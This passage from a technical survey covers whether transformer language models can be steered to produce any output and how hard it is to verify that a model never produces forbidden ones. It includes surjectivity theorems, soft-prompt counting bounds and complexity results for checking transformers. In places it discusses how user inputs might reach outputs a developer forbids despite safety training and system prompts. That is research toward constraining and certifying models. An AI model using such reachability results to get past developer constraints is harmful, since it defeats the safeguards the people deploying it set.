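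Cheng and colleagues tested SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, which have 3 to 4 billion parameters. When the first message contained only the request, none of them covered the full range of formality within five turns. When it also included five examples, with formality from 0% to 100%, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Examples helped Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B more than feedback did, since one turn with examples covered more of the range than five turns without. Feedback helped SmolLM3-3B more than examples did.

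Even with feedback, the replies often overshot the target instead of settling on it, although the user's message contained both numbers. In one conversation, a request for 25.65% produced a text that scored 12.27%, then one that scored 25.24%. In another, a request for 96.31% produced texts that scored between 99.62% and 99.72%, although the program kept reporting that they were too formal. In the few conversations that Cheng and colleagues read closely, Qwen3-4B picked the example nearest to the request and then changed a word or two at a time.

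They also tried properties that a program can measure exactly. The share of the range that each model covered, after five turns with examples, varied widely from task to task:

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, 0 to 100% | Below 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Text length, 1 to 10 characters | Below 80% | Below 80% | 80% |
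| Even or odd number | Below 100% | 100% | Below 100% |

A model's result on one task is a poor predictor of its result on another. Qwen3-4B was the best model at formality and the worst at word length, where it tended to produce stock sentences. Sampling tokens instead of choosing them greedily did not change the overall pattern.

Coverage rose steadily with size across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on formality requests without examples, while accuracy improved mostly among the smaller models and then levelled off. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. All of these are small models with public weights, so the percentages are a poor guide to the largest current ones. Cheng and colleagues also stress that each guarantee holds only for the chosen inputs, contexts and scoring program.

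### Reaching an output and hitting a target

An average error of 0.25 needs a comparison. If both the request and the output are random numbers between 0 and 1, independent of each other, the average distance between them is

$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 |x-y|\,dx\,dy = \frac13.$$

The 14-billion-parameter model did better than this. A system that always produced a text of formality 0.5 would also have an average error of 0.25, but its reachable set would contain only that value. A system that ignored the request and produced texts of random formality would have a larger error, 1/3, yet its outputs would cover the entire range and it would pass the coverage test. Neither coverage nor accuracy therefore implies the other.

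Both kinds of gap appear in the experiments. Two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, covered the full range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and produced saturation was below 0.1. Conversely, SmolLM3-3B was not controllable when asked for an even or odd number, although its average accuracy was high. If there is just one context from which the model never produces an even number, "even" is removed from the estimated controllable set, but the average barely changes.

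Under greedy decoding, a user can work around poor accuracy if coverage is good. If a request for 30% reliably gives 60% in some context, a user who wants 60% can ask for 30%. Cheng and colleagues' procedure records which input led to which output, so its records can serve as a lookup table for the contexts it sampled, but the table may be wrong for a new context. A large reachable set means that many outputs have an input that produces them, but to steer the model, the user still has to choose the right input.

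### Counting the outputs

Counting the possible prompts gives an upper bound on the size of the reachable set. Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces one text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000 times as many eleven-token texts as ten-token prompts. Ten-token prompts can therefore produce at most one in 50,000 of all eleven-token texts, and each additional output token divides this limit by 50,000 again. This limit did not affect the results of Bhargava and colleagues because their outputs were single tokens.

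Soft prompts allow more outputs, since one vector can hold much more information than one token. A vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers has 32,768 bits. According to *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), this is enough to encode about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. In experiments, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 trained vectors, or 448 per vector.

Meyer and colleagues turned this kind of count into a theorem. Suppose that all entries of the vectors have size at most $r$, and that the model cannot distinguish entries that differ by less than $\varepsilon$. Then $m$ prompt vectors of $d$ numbers each can produce at most

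$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

different texts. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^n$ texts of length $n$, so some of them must be unreachable once

$$n > \frac{d\,\ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln V}\, m.$$

The critical length is proportional to the number of prompt vectors. Beyond that length, each extra token divides the upper bound on the reachable share by $V$.

They tested this on models from the Pythia, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families, with up to 3 billion parameters. For each length, they chose 20 target texts and searched for a soft prompt that makes the frozen model reproduce each text exactly. For a given number of prompt vectors, nearly every search succeeded up to a certain length, after which the success rate fell quickly. In the model they show in detail, the length at which half the searches succeeded was almost exactly proportional to the number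 of vectors, from one to five. The simplest form of the bound was 8 to 20 times the measured length per vector. A refined form, which accounts for the uneven shape of the embedding space and for some tokens being harder to reach than others, was 5 to 11 times the measured length.

The models could reproduce longer passages from books than strings of random tokens. This matters for control because nearly all of the $V^n$ texts are gibberish. The count implies that most texts can't be reached from a short prompt, but not which ones, and the few that can be reached may include every text a developer wants to forbid.

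Meyer and colleagues also derived a limit for prompts of any length, under the stronger assumption that the model cannot distinguish two prompts whose vectors have nearly the same distribution. The number of reachable texts is then finite, but the limit is a number raised to the power $(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)^d$. Even if $r$ equalled $\varepsilon$, this exponent would have 245 digits for $d = 512$. As evidence for such a limit, they present an experiment in which models trained to copy strings of up to 50 tokens copied somewhat longer strings correctly and then failed abruptly. The theoretical limit is far too high to explain this failure. More likely, the models did not generalise beyond the training length.

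### Every output vector has an input

For vectors instead of text, one theorem points the other way. In many recent transformers, each layer normalises its input before doing anything else and then adds its result to the original vector. If $f$ is the attention or feed-forward part, the layer computes

$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

Layer normalisation (LN) subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their spread, and then rescales and shifts the result by fixed amounts. Before the rescaling, the vector has length at most $\sqrt{d}$ whatever the size of $x$, which is 22.6 for $d = 512$. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved that $g$ is surjective for every continuous $f$, meaning that every vector $y$ has an input $x$ with $g(x) = y$.

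The proof uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which states that if a continuous function maps a solid ball into itself, at least one point of the ball stays where it is.

1. The normalised vectors all lie in a bounded region. Since $f$ is continuous, there is a number $M$ such that $\|f(\mathrm{LN}(x))\| \leq M$ for every $x$.
2. Choose any target $y$, and define $F(x) = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$.
3. The length of $F(x)$ is at most $R = \|y\| + M$ for every $x$, so $F$ maps the ball of radius $R$ into itself.
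4. By Brouwer's theorem, there is a point $x^*$ in the ball with $F(x^*) = x^*$, which means that $x^* = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x^*))$.
5. Moving the last term to the other side gives $g(x^*) = x^* + f(\mathrm{LN}(x^*)) = y$.

(The proof requires LN to be continuous. Dividing by the spread is undefined if all entries are equal, but the small constant that software adds to the variance removes this problem.)

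The result is easy to see in one dimension, where a bounded function such as $-5\tanh(x)$ can replace the normalised part, giving $g(x) = x - 5\tanh(x)$. The tanh term is never larger than 5 in size, so $g(x)$ goes from very negative to very positive as $x$ does. Because $g$ is continuous, it takes every value in between. For example, $g(x) = 2$ at about $x = 7$. Brouwer's theorem extends this argument to vectors.

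The same proof works for a whole sequence of vectors at once. A chain of surjective functions is surjective, so a stack of such layers can produce every possible matrix of output vectors. The theorem holds for all weights, so training a model never to produce certain outputs cannot change this property as long as the architecture stays the same.

A model with this property can also make almost any token its top choice. Let $h_i$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for token $i$, and suppose $h_i \cdot h_i$ is greater than $h_i \cdot h_j$ for every other token $j$. An output vector in the direction of $h_i$ then gives token $i$ the highest score, and a longer vector brings its probability closer to 1. Some tokens may fail the condition. For example, if three tokens have the one-dimensional rows −1, 0 and 1, an output $b$ gives them the scores $-b$, 0 and $b$, so the middle token never has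 the highest score alone. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that this can happen in language models, but that every token probably remains predictable in practice.

### Layers that are not surjective

The theorem depends on both normalising first and adding the original vector back. If normalisation comes last, as in the original transformer of Vaswani and colleagues, the outputs have limited length, so they cannot fill the whole space.

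Softmax attention alone may also miss many outputs. Jiang and Haghtalab call an architecture almost always surjective if, for all weights except a set with zero volume, it can produce all outputs except a set with zero volume. They proved that softmax attention does not have this property.

A one-dimensional example with two tokens $a_1$ and $a_2$ and a causal mask shows why. Let the values be the tokens themselves, and let the score of key $a_j$ for query $a_i$ be $-a_j a_i$. The first token attends only to itself, so the first output is $a_1$. If it has to be 0, then $a_1 = 0$, and the second output is

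$$\frac{1 \cdot 0 + e^{-a_2^2}\, a_2}{1 + e^{-a_2^2}} = \frac{a_2}{1 + e^{a_2^2}}.$$

A larger $a_2$ gets so much less attention that its contribution shrinks. The expression is never greater than 0.28, so no input produces the outputs 0 and 1. The desired outputs remain unreachable after small changes to them or to the weights, so both the set of weights with this limitation and the set of unreachable outputs have positive volume.

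A plain feed-forward layer with ReLU activations is not surjective if all the weights going into one output coordinate are positive, because that coordinate cannot fall below its offset. By contrast, Jiang and Haghtalab proved that one form of linear attention, which omits the softmax, is almost always surjective.

### Limits of the surjectivity theorem

The theorem assumes that the user can choose any input vector at every position. A chatbot user can enter only text, and text inputs cannot produce every output vector because there are only countably many texts. Many output vectors lead to the same token, so producing a given text does not require every vector, but the theorem does not establish that text inputs can produce the ones it does require.

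The surjectivity theorem also describes a single pass through the network, in which the user supplies as many input vectors as there are outputs. A chatbot instead feeds each output back into the model. Jiang and Haghtalab considered a version of this loop in which the output vector at the last position becomes the next input vector, and proved that it is not surjective for any choice of weights. Each layer adds only a bounded correction, so all the layers together move a vector by at most some distance $C$. The second output therefore lies within $C$ of the first, and no prompt makes the first output zero and the second longer than $C$. The same bound that makes a single pass surjective prevents the two-step loop from being surjective. Real chatbots feed back the vector of the chosen token instead of the output vector, so neither theorem settles what they can produce.

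This difference in set-up also explains why the theorem does not contradict Meyer and colleagues. They count the texts that a few vectors of bounded size and finite precision can produce in a loop, whereas Jiang and Haghtalab allow one exact vector of any size for every output.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that an input exists but gives no way to find it, and finding it may be very hard in the worst case. For GPT-2, a small and old model, Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors for all 45 texts they tried. Some of the texts were sentences from 2025 newspaper articles, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training. We therefore can't infer that a model learned a sentence from its training data just because some input vectors make it output that sentence.

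Surjectivity is also no evidence of a model's abilities. The function that returns its input unchanged is surjective, but its users learn nothing from it. To apply the theorem to a harmful text, a person must already have the text. Jiang and Haghtalab consider the risk greater for robots, where the desired output may be a known movement. They studied a controller that receives a new observation before each action, and proved that almost every sequence of actions has a sequence of observations that produces it. Each action has its own free input, so the obstacle in the two-step loop does not arise. The result assumes that an observation can be any vector, including ones that a real camera or sensor may never produce.

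### Who supplies the input

Steering requires the reachable set to contain every target, while constraining requires it to lie inside the permitted set $K$ from every context. Both requirements can be met only if every target is permitted. The ideal for a developer is then a model that can produce everything in $K$ and nothing else, such as stories of any formality but none with insults. A single controllability score cannot show how close a model comes to this ideal, because it does not distinguish permitted outputs from forbidden ones.

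Developers often start the context with their own instructions, called a system prompt, and users write the rest. If users can control a model on some set of outputs from every starting context, then by definition they can get any of those outputs whatever the system prompt says, which limits the developer's control. The formality experiment does not test this conflict, because its contexts were neutral openings and none of them told the model to resist the user's request.

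The available evidence is more useful for steering a model toward an output than for preventing one. Finding a single input that produces an output proves that the output is reachable, but ruling it out requires an argument about all inputs. The upper bounds described above either apply to one attention layer or limit how many texts are reachable without identifying which ones.

Jiang and Haghtalab take their theorem as further evidence that safety training alone is not a sufficient defence. The theorem directly supports this for systems that accept arbitrary vectors, because it holds whatever the weights are. For a chatbot that accepts only text, it shows that the architecture does not prevent input vectors from producing harmful outputs, but not that any text prompt produces them. In both cases, constraints outside these layers still work. If a mask removes a token before the program can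 choose it, or a final layer keeps every output in $K$, no input can produce the forbidden outputs, even though the earlier layers are surjective.

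## Checking that a given transformer has a property

A developer may have a transformer that never produces a forbidden output and still be unable to confirm it, because tests leave nearly all possible prompts untried. Verification would settle the question by proving that the network has the property on every input in a stated set. (If a mask or a final layer already enforces the rule, nobody has to check the rest of the network.)

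### From forbidden outputs to accepted inputs

Suppose a network computes one number from a text and accepts the text if the number reaches some threshold. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a given network accepts at least one text. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied this problem in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* because almost every verification task contains it.

One can check, for example, that a model never ranks a certain token first by adding a layer that subtracts the highest score among the other tokens from that token's score. The extended network accepts an input if the result is zero or more, so the model obeys the rule exactly when the extended network accepts no input. If satisfiability is hard to decide, then it is also hard to decide whether any input gives a forbidden output.

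Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange considered encoders, which process the whole text in one pass without a mask. Their first result is that no algorithm can decide satisfiability for every network in an idealised class with exact numbers, hardmax attention, and a positional encoding that includes both the position $i$ and the sum $0 + 1 + \cdots + i$.

The proof uses tiling systems, each of which is a finite set of tile types with rules about which types may be next to each other horizontally and vertically. The task is to fill a triangle with any number of rows, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, starting and ending with given types. No algorithm can decide for every tiling system whether this is possible, because a row of tiles can represent the tape of a Turing machine at one moment, and the vertical rules can enforce the machine's steps. A valid tiling then exists only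 if the machine reaches its final state.

For each tiling system, there is a four-layer transformer that reads a triangle row by row as a text and accepts it if the tiling is valid:

1. The first two layers compute the row and column of each tile from its position in the text.
2. In the third layer, one head attends to the previous tile, one to the next tile, and one to the tile below. If the rows are numbered from 0, the tile below a tile in row $i$ comes $i+1$ places later in the text.
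3. Feed-forward networks compare these tiles with the rules and mark any violation.
4. The fourth layer gathers the marks from all positions, and the network accepts if there are none.

This transformer accepts some text exactly when a valid tiling exists, so an algorithm for satisfiability would also solve the tiling problem. Limiting the precision to a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ does not help, because the numbers in the construction grow only polynomially with the text length $n$.

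### Bounded inputs and fixed precision

Undecidability requires inputs of unlimited length. If texts are limited to $n$ tokens, a program can try them all, but Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that the problem is still hard. It is NP-complete if $n$ is written in unary, as $n$ strokes, and NEXPTIME-complete if $n$ is written in binary. In both cases, an algorithm guesses a text and runs the network on it, which takes time polynomial in $n$. In unary, $n$ takes up $n$ symbols, so the time is polynomial in the size of the problem. In binary, one million takes only 20 digits, so the time is exponential in the size of the problem.

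Once someone has found a violation, a single run of the network confirms it. Confirming that there are no violations is harder. According to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), this is co-NP-complete on a bounded domain, even for transformers with two causal attention layers of one head each. Unless NP = co-NP, some of these networks have no violations but also no short proof of that fact.

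Satisfiability is decidable even for texts of unlimited length if the transformer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as computers do. If the positional encoding is also periodic, every very long accepted text contains stretches that can be removed without changing the output. A network that accepts at least one text therefore accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the network's size, so searching up to that length decides satisfiability. This puts the problem in NEXPTIME. With arbitrary positional encodings, the problem is still decidable but NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time.

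Deployed models have fixed-width numbers and a maximum context length, so undecidability does not apply to a single pass through them. But checking every possible input is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a context of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts has about 470,000 digits.

### Softmax and polynomial equations

The tiling proof relies on hardmax, so it left the softmax case open. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved that satisfiability is undecidable for softmax transformers with only two attention layers, even without a mask or positional encodings. The output of such a network depends only on how often each token occurs, but the network can test the sign of any polynomial in those counts.

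The network multiplies counts by averaging. For example, in a text of five tokens (three a's, one b and an end marker), a head that weights all tokens equally computes the share of b's, which is 0.2. A feed-forward layer then writes 0.2 at every a and 0 at every other token. The average of these five numbers is 0.12, which is the product of the two counts, $3 \times 1$, divided by $5^2$. Repeating this gives products of more counts, and a final layer adds them with the right coefficients. The powers of the text length in the denominator are positive, so they do not affect the sign.

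Hilbert's tenth problem was to find a method for deciding whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Matiyasevich, building on work by Davis, Putnam and Robinson, proved that no such method exists. For every equation there is a transformer that accepts a text exactly when the text's token counts solve the equation, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary transformer of this kind accepts at least one text. Two layers are enough because every polynomial equation can be rewritten as a system of quadratic equations.

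Even a simple equation can defeat testing. Let $x$ be the number of a's and $y$ the number of b's, and let the network accept if $y$ is at least 1 and

$$x^2 - 61y^2 = 1.$$

The smallest solution is $x = 1{,}766{,}319{,}049$ and $y = 226{,}153{,}980$. The network therefore rejects every text of fewer than 1.99 billion letters but accepts one of about that length. Mathematicians have a method for solving equations of this form, but no method works for all polynomial equations in whole numbers.

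### Compact networks with very long counterexamples

With fixed precision, checking is difficult because a small transformer can describe a very complicated set of texts. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) measures this by comparing the size of a transformer with the size of the smallest finite automaton that accepts the same texts.

One of their examples is a network that accepts texts such as 0000a#0001b#0010a#…#1111b#, in which a four-bit number counts from 0 to 15. At each # sign, an attention head looks up the previous # sign, and the network checks that the number has risen by one. The shortest accepted text has 96 symbols. Each additional bit adds only a little to the network but more than doubles the length of the text.

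Arranging such sequences as the rows of a grid with $2^N$ columns gives much longer texts. The $N$-bit number is the address of a column, so a head that attends to the most recent earlier occurrence of the same number finds the cell in the same column of the previous row. The network can therefore check a tiling that represents a Turing machine with $2^N$ tape cells. If this machine counts through all binary numbers of $2^N$ digits before it halts, the tiling needs at least $2^{2^N}$ rows. For $N = 10$ that is about $10^{308}$ rows, although the network's size is only polynomial in $N$.

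If an automaton accepts at least one text, it accepts one no longer than its number of states. An automaton that accepts exactly these texts therefore needs at least $2^{2^N}$ states, doubly exponentially more than the size of the transformer. A recurrent network with fixed precision that accepts the same texts has to be exponentially larger than the transformer.

This compactness makes checking hard. It is easy to find out whether an automaton accepts any text by following its transitions from the starting state, but the time this takes depends on the number of states. A transformer is a much shorter description of an equally complicated set of texts. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that deciding whether one of their transformers accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that in the worst case it takes memory exponential in the size of the network. Deciding whether two transformers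 accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete. A developer faces this second problem when trying to prove that replacing a model with a cheaper one has changed nothing.

The two papers on fixed precision study different networks. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange allow softmax or hardmax attention and arbitrary positional encodings, but no mask. Bergsträßer and colleagues use masks and no other information about position, and each head returns the vector at the first or last position with the highest score. With a mask, a head can find the most recent match at any distance, which it cannot do with a periodic encoding and no mask. If every head attends backward and picks the earliest match instead, the problem is again in NEXPTIME.

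| Network | Texts | Does it accept any text? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardmax, exact or $\log n$ precision | Any length | Undecidable |
| Softmax, two layers, no positions | Any length | Undecidable |
| Any class that includes the hardmax networks above | Up to $n$ tokens | NP-complete ($n$ in unary), NEXPTIME-complete ($n$ in binary) |
| Fixed precision, periodic positions, no mask | Any length | In NEXPTIME |
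| Fixed precision, arbitrary positions, no mask | Any length | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| One position per head, masks | Any length | EXPSPACE-complete |

These are worst cases, and a violation that takes $10^{308}$ symbols to trigger is harmless because nobody can enter an input that long. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode such large counters and are therefore easier to check. They leave open how compact fixed-precision softmax transformers are.

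A language model produces probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) translates such models into weighted automata. The matrices it needs grow in size like $V^{2\theta}$, where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $\theta$ is a truncation parameter. With $V = 50{,}000$ and $\theta = 5$, $V^{2\theta}$ is about $10^{47}$. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real-world transformer.

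### The argument from Rice's theorem

Some people make the more sweeping argument that nobody can verify the alignment of any AI system. They rely on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of what programs compute. A non-trivial property is one that some programs have and others do not, such as "never produces a harmful output".

To see why the theorem holds for this property, suppose a verifier could decide it for every program. For any program $M$ that does nothing harmful itself, we can write a new program that runs $M$ silently and then prints something harmful. The new program is safe exactly when $M$ runs forever. The verifier could therefore decide whether $M$ halts, which Turing proved impossible in general.

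Rice's theorem requires a class of programs that can compute every computable function. It does not cover a single pass through a transformer, which always halts after a fixed number of operations for each input length, so the undecidability results for encoders needed separate proofs. The theorem does apply to idealised transformers that write a chain of thought of unlimited length, because they are Turing-complete. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) also disputes the general argument and concludes that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait.

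Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that the problem is undecidable for arbitrary systems but reply that developers do not have to verify arbitrary systems. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is right about every program, but it leaves open proofs about one program or about infinitely many programs of a suitable kind. A developer can start with components that provably have the property and combine them only by operations that preserve it, so that every resulting system provably has the property too.

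They also propose that every system should be certain to halt. A network that takes $L$ bits of input halts on every input, so a program could in principle check all $2^L$ of them. Ten tokens of 16 bits each would require about $10^{48}$ runs. A design that needs less computation passes each output to a judge, a program that checks whether the output is acceptable, and replaces any rejected output with a fixed answer that the judge accepts. An agent that calls a model in a loop may never stop, so it also needs a limit on the number of steps.

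This reply refutes the claim that verified systems are impossible, but it leaves most of the practical problem unsolved. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge. The reply also does not show that any highly capable system can be built from components with known proofs.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a proof about one halting system does not carry over to whatever the system becomes after it modifies itself. By a version of Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for arbitrary self-modifying programs whether the next modification will preserve a safety property. But this result is again about arbitrary programs, and a developer can restrict the system. They can freeze a transformer's weights, which prevents open-ended self-modification, or accept only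 modifications that come with a new proof. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a loss of generality, because the paper defines a general system as one capable of open-ended self-modification. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a useful system needs that capability.

### Networks that are easy to certify

There is also a universal approximation theorem for networks built together with their proofs. The theorem uses interval analysis, which replaces each input number with a range and computes a range for every later number in the network. The final range always contains every possible output, but it may be wider than necessary. For $x$ between 0 and 1, interval analysis gives $x - x$ the range $[-1, 1]$, because it treats the two occurrences of $x$ as unrelated.

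Two networks can therefore compute the same function and differ in how easy they are to certify. The formulas

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x))$$

agree for every $x$, and their values always lie between 0 and 1. For inputs between 0 and 2, interval analysis gives the first the range $[-1, 2]$ and the second the exact range $[0, 1]$. It can thus prove only for the second that the output never exceeds 1. Baader and colleagues use a similar pair to argue that ordinary universal approximation is not enough for this kind of proof.

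Their theorem about ReLU networks closes this gap by providing a network whose outputs interval analysis can bound almost exactly on every box of inputs. They construct it by cutting the target function into thin horizontal slices and building each slice from spikes. The error from interval analysis of a slice is at most the slice's height, and only a few slices contribute an error for any box. So if the function obeys a rule with a margin, some network also obeys the rule and has a simple proof that it does.

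*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most common activation functions and studied the computation required. Both constructions are exponential in the size of the domain. Baader and colleagues' construction places spikes on boxes of a grid, and a grid with ten intervals along each of ten coordinates contains about $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ boxes, counting those that span several intervals.

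Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, constructing a provably robust network requires a lot of computation in general. A network can encode a Boolean formula so that its highest output is close to 1 if some assignment makes the formula true, and close to 0 otherwise. Bounding the network's range accurately is therefore at least as hard as solving the satisfiability problem for formulas. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues conclude that constructing a provably robust network is hard even when starting from one that is already robust.

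Such networks were also hard to find by training. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small images. In 2019, Baader and colleagues reported that the best network certified on it by this kind of method classified 49.5% of the images correctly. For 32.0% of the images, interval analysis proved that small changes to the pixels could not make the answer wrong. Ordinary networks were more than 95% accurate on unaltered images.

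### Proofs about small trained transformers

A proof about a network that wasn't designed for the purpose has to start from its trained weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no feed-forward layer, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

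There are only $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a program can run the network on all of them. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks solve the task. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and it copies whatever it attends to. A proof based on this account only has to check the sequences with at most three different numbers, which it uses to bound the behaviour on all the others. It takes $2^{25}$ operations, about four million times fewer, and proves an accuracy of at least 95.3% on average across the networks.

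Even shorter proofs gave much weaker guarantees. One with about $2^{21}$ operations proved an accuracy of only 70.2%, and some variants proved almost nothing. The guarantees weaken because parts of the weights look like noise. This noise hardly affects the answers in practice, but a proof has to allow for it combining in the worst possible way, and the assumed errors grow from one component to the next. A deep model has far more components in which this can happen.

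These proofs also bound average accuracy. An accuracy of 95.3% would allow about 790,000 wrong answers among the 17 million inputs, so such a bound cannot show that a property holds for every input. The number of operations no longer grows exponentially with the length of the input, but it still grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. For 50,000 tokens, the cube is about $10^{14}$.

### Verifying a program instead of the weights

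Another approach is to verify a readable program that does the same task as a transformer. C-RASP is a small programming language designed to express what transformers can learn. Its rules count the positions so far that meet some condition, and compare the counts. For example, a program that recognises correctly nested brackets counts the opening and closing brackets so far and marks a violation wherever closing brackets outnumber opening ones. It accepts if there are no violations and the final counts are equal.

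Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, built the first tool that checks such programs automatically. It translates them into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has powerful checkers. The tool can also write programs. It starts with labelled examples and changes one rule at a time, mostly keeping changes that reduce the number of errors. The checker then compares the program with a specification. If the two differ on some text, the checker returns that text, and the search continues with it as a new example. The final program therefore matches the specification on inputs of every length.

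The tool was tested on 18 simple formal languages, with a time limit of 300 seconds. It found an equivalent program for 15 of them when given a complete specification, and succeeded on 11 when given labelled examples and a partial specification. Verification took between 6 and 91 seconds in the successful runs. No tool can succeed on every C-RASP program, because it is undecidable whether a given program accepts at least one input.

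The proofs cover the C-RASP programs, not trained transformers. Existing translations into C-RASP work only for a special class of idealised transformers, so a developer who wants the guarantee must use the program instead of the network. C-RASP also cannot express some rules that transformers learn well, because it can compare counts only with linear formulas. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained transformers to judge whether the number of b's in a text is at most the $k$-th power of the number of a's, for $k$ from 1 to 5. No C-RASP program can express this rule for $k \geq 2$. The transformers were about 99% accurate on texts of up to 500 letters, the longest in training, and at least 94% accurate on texts of 501 to 1,000 letters.
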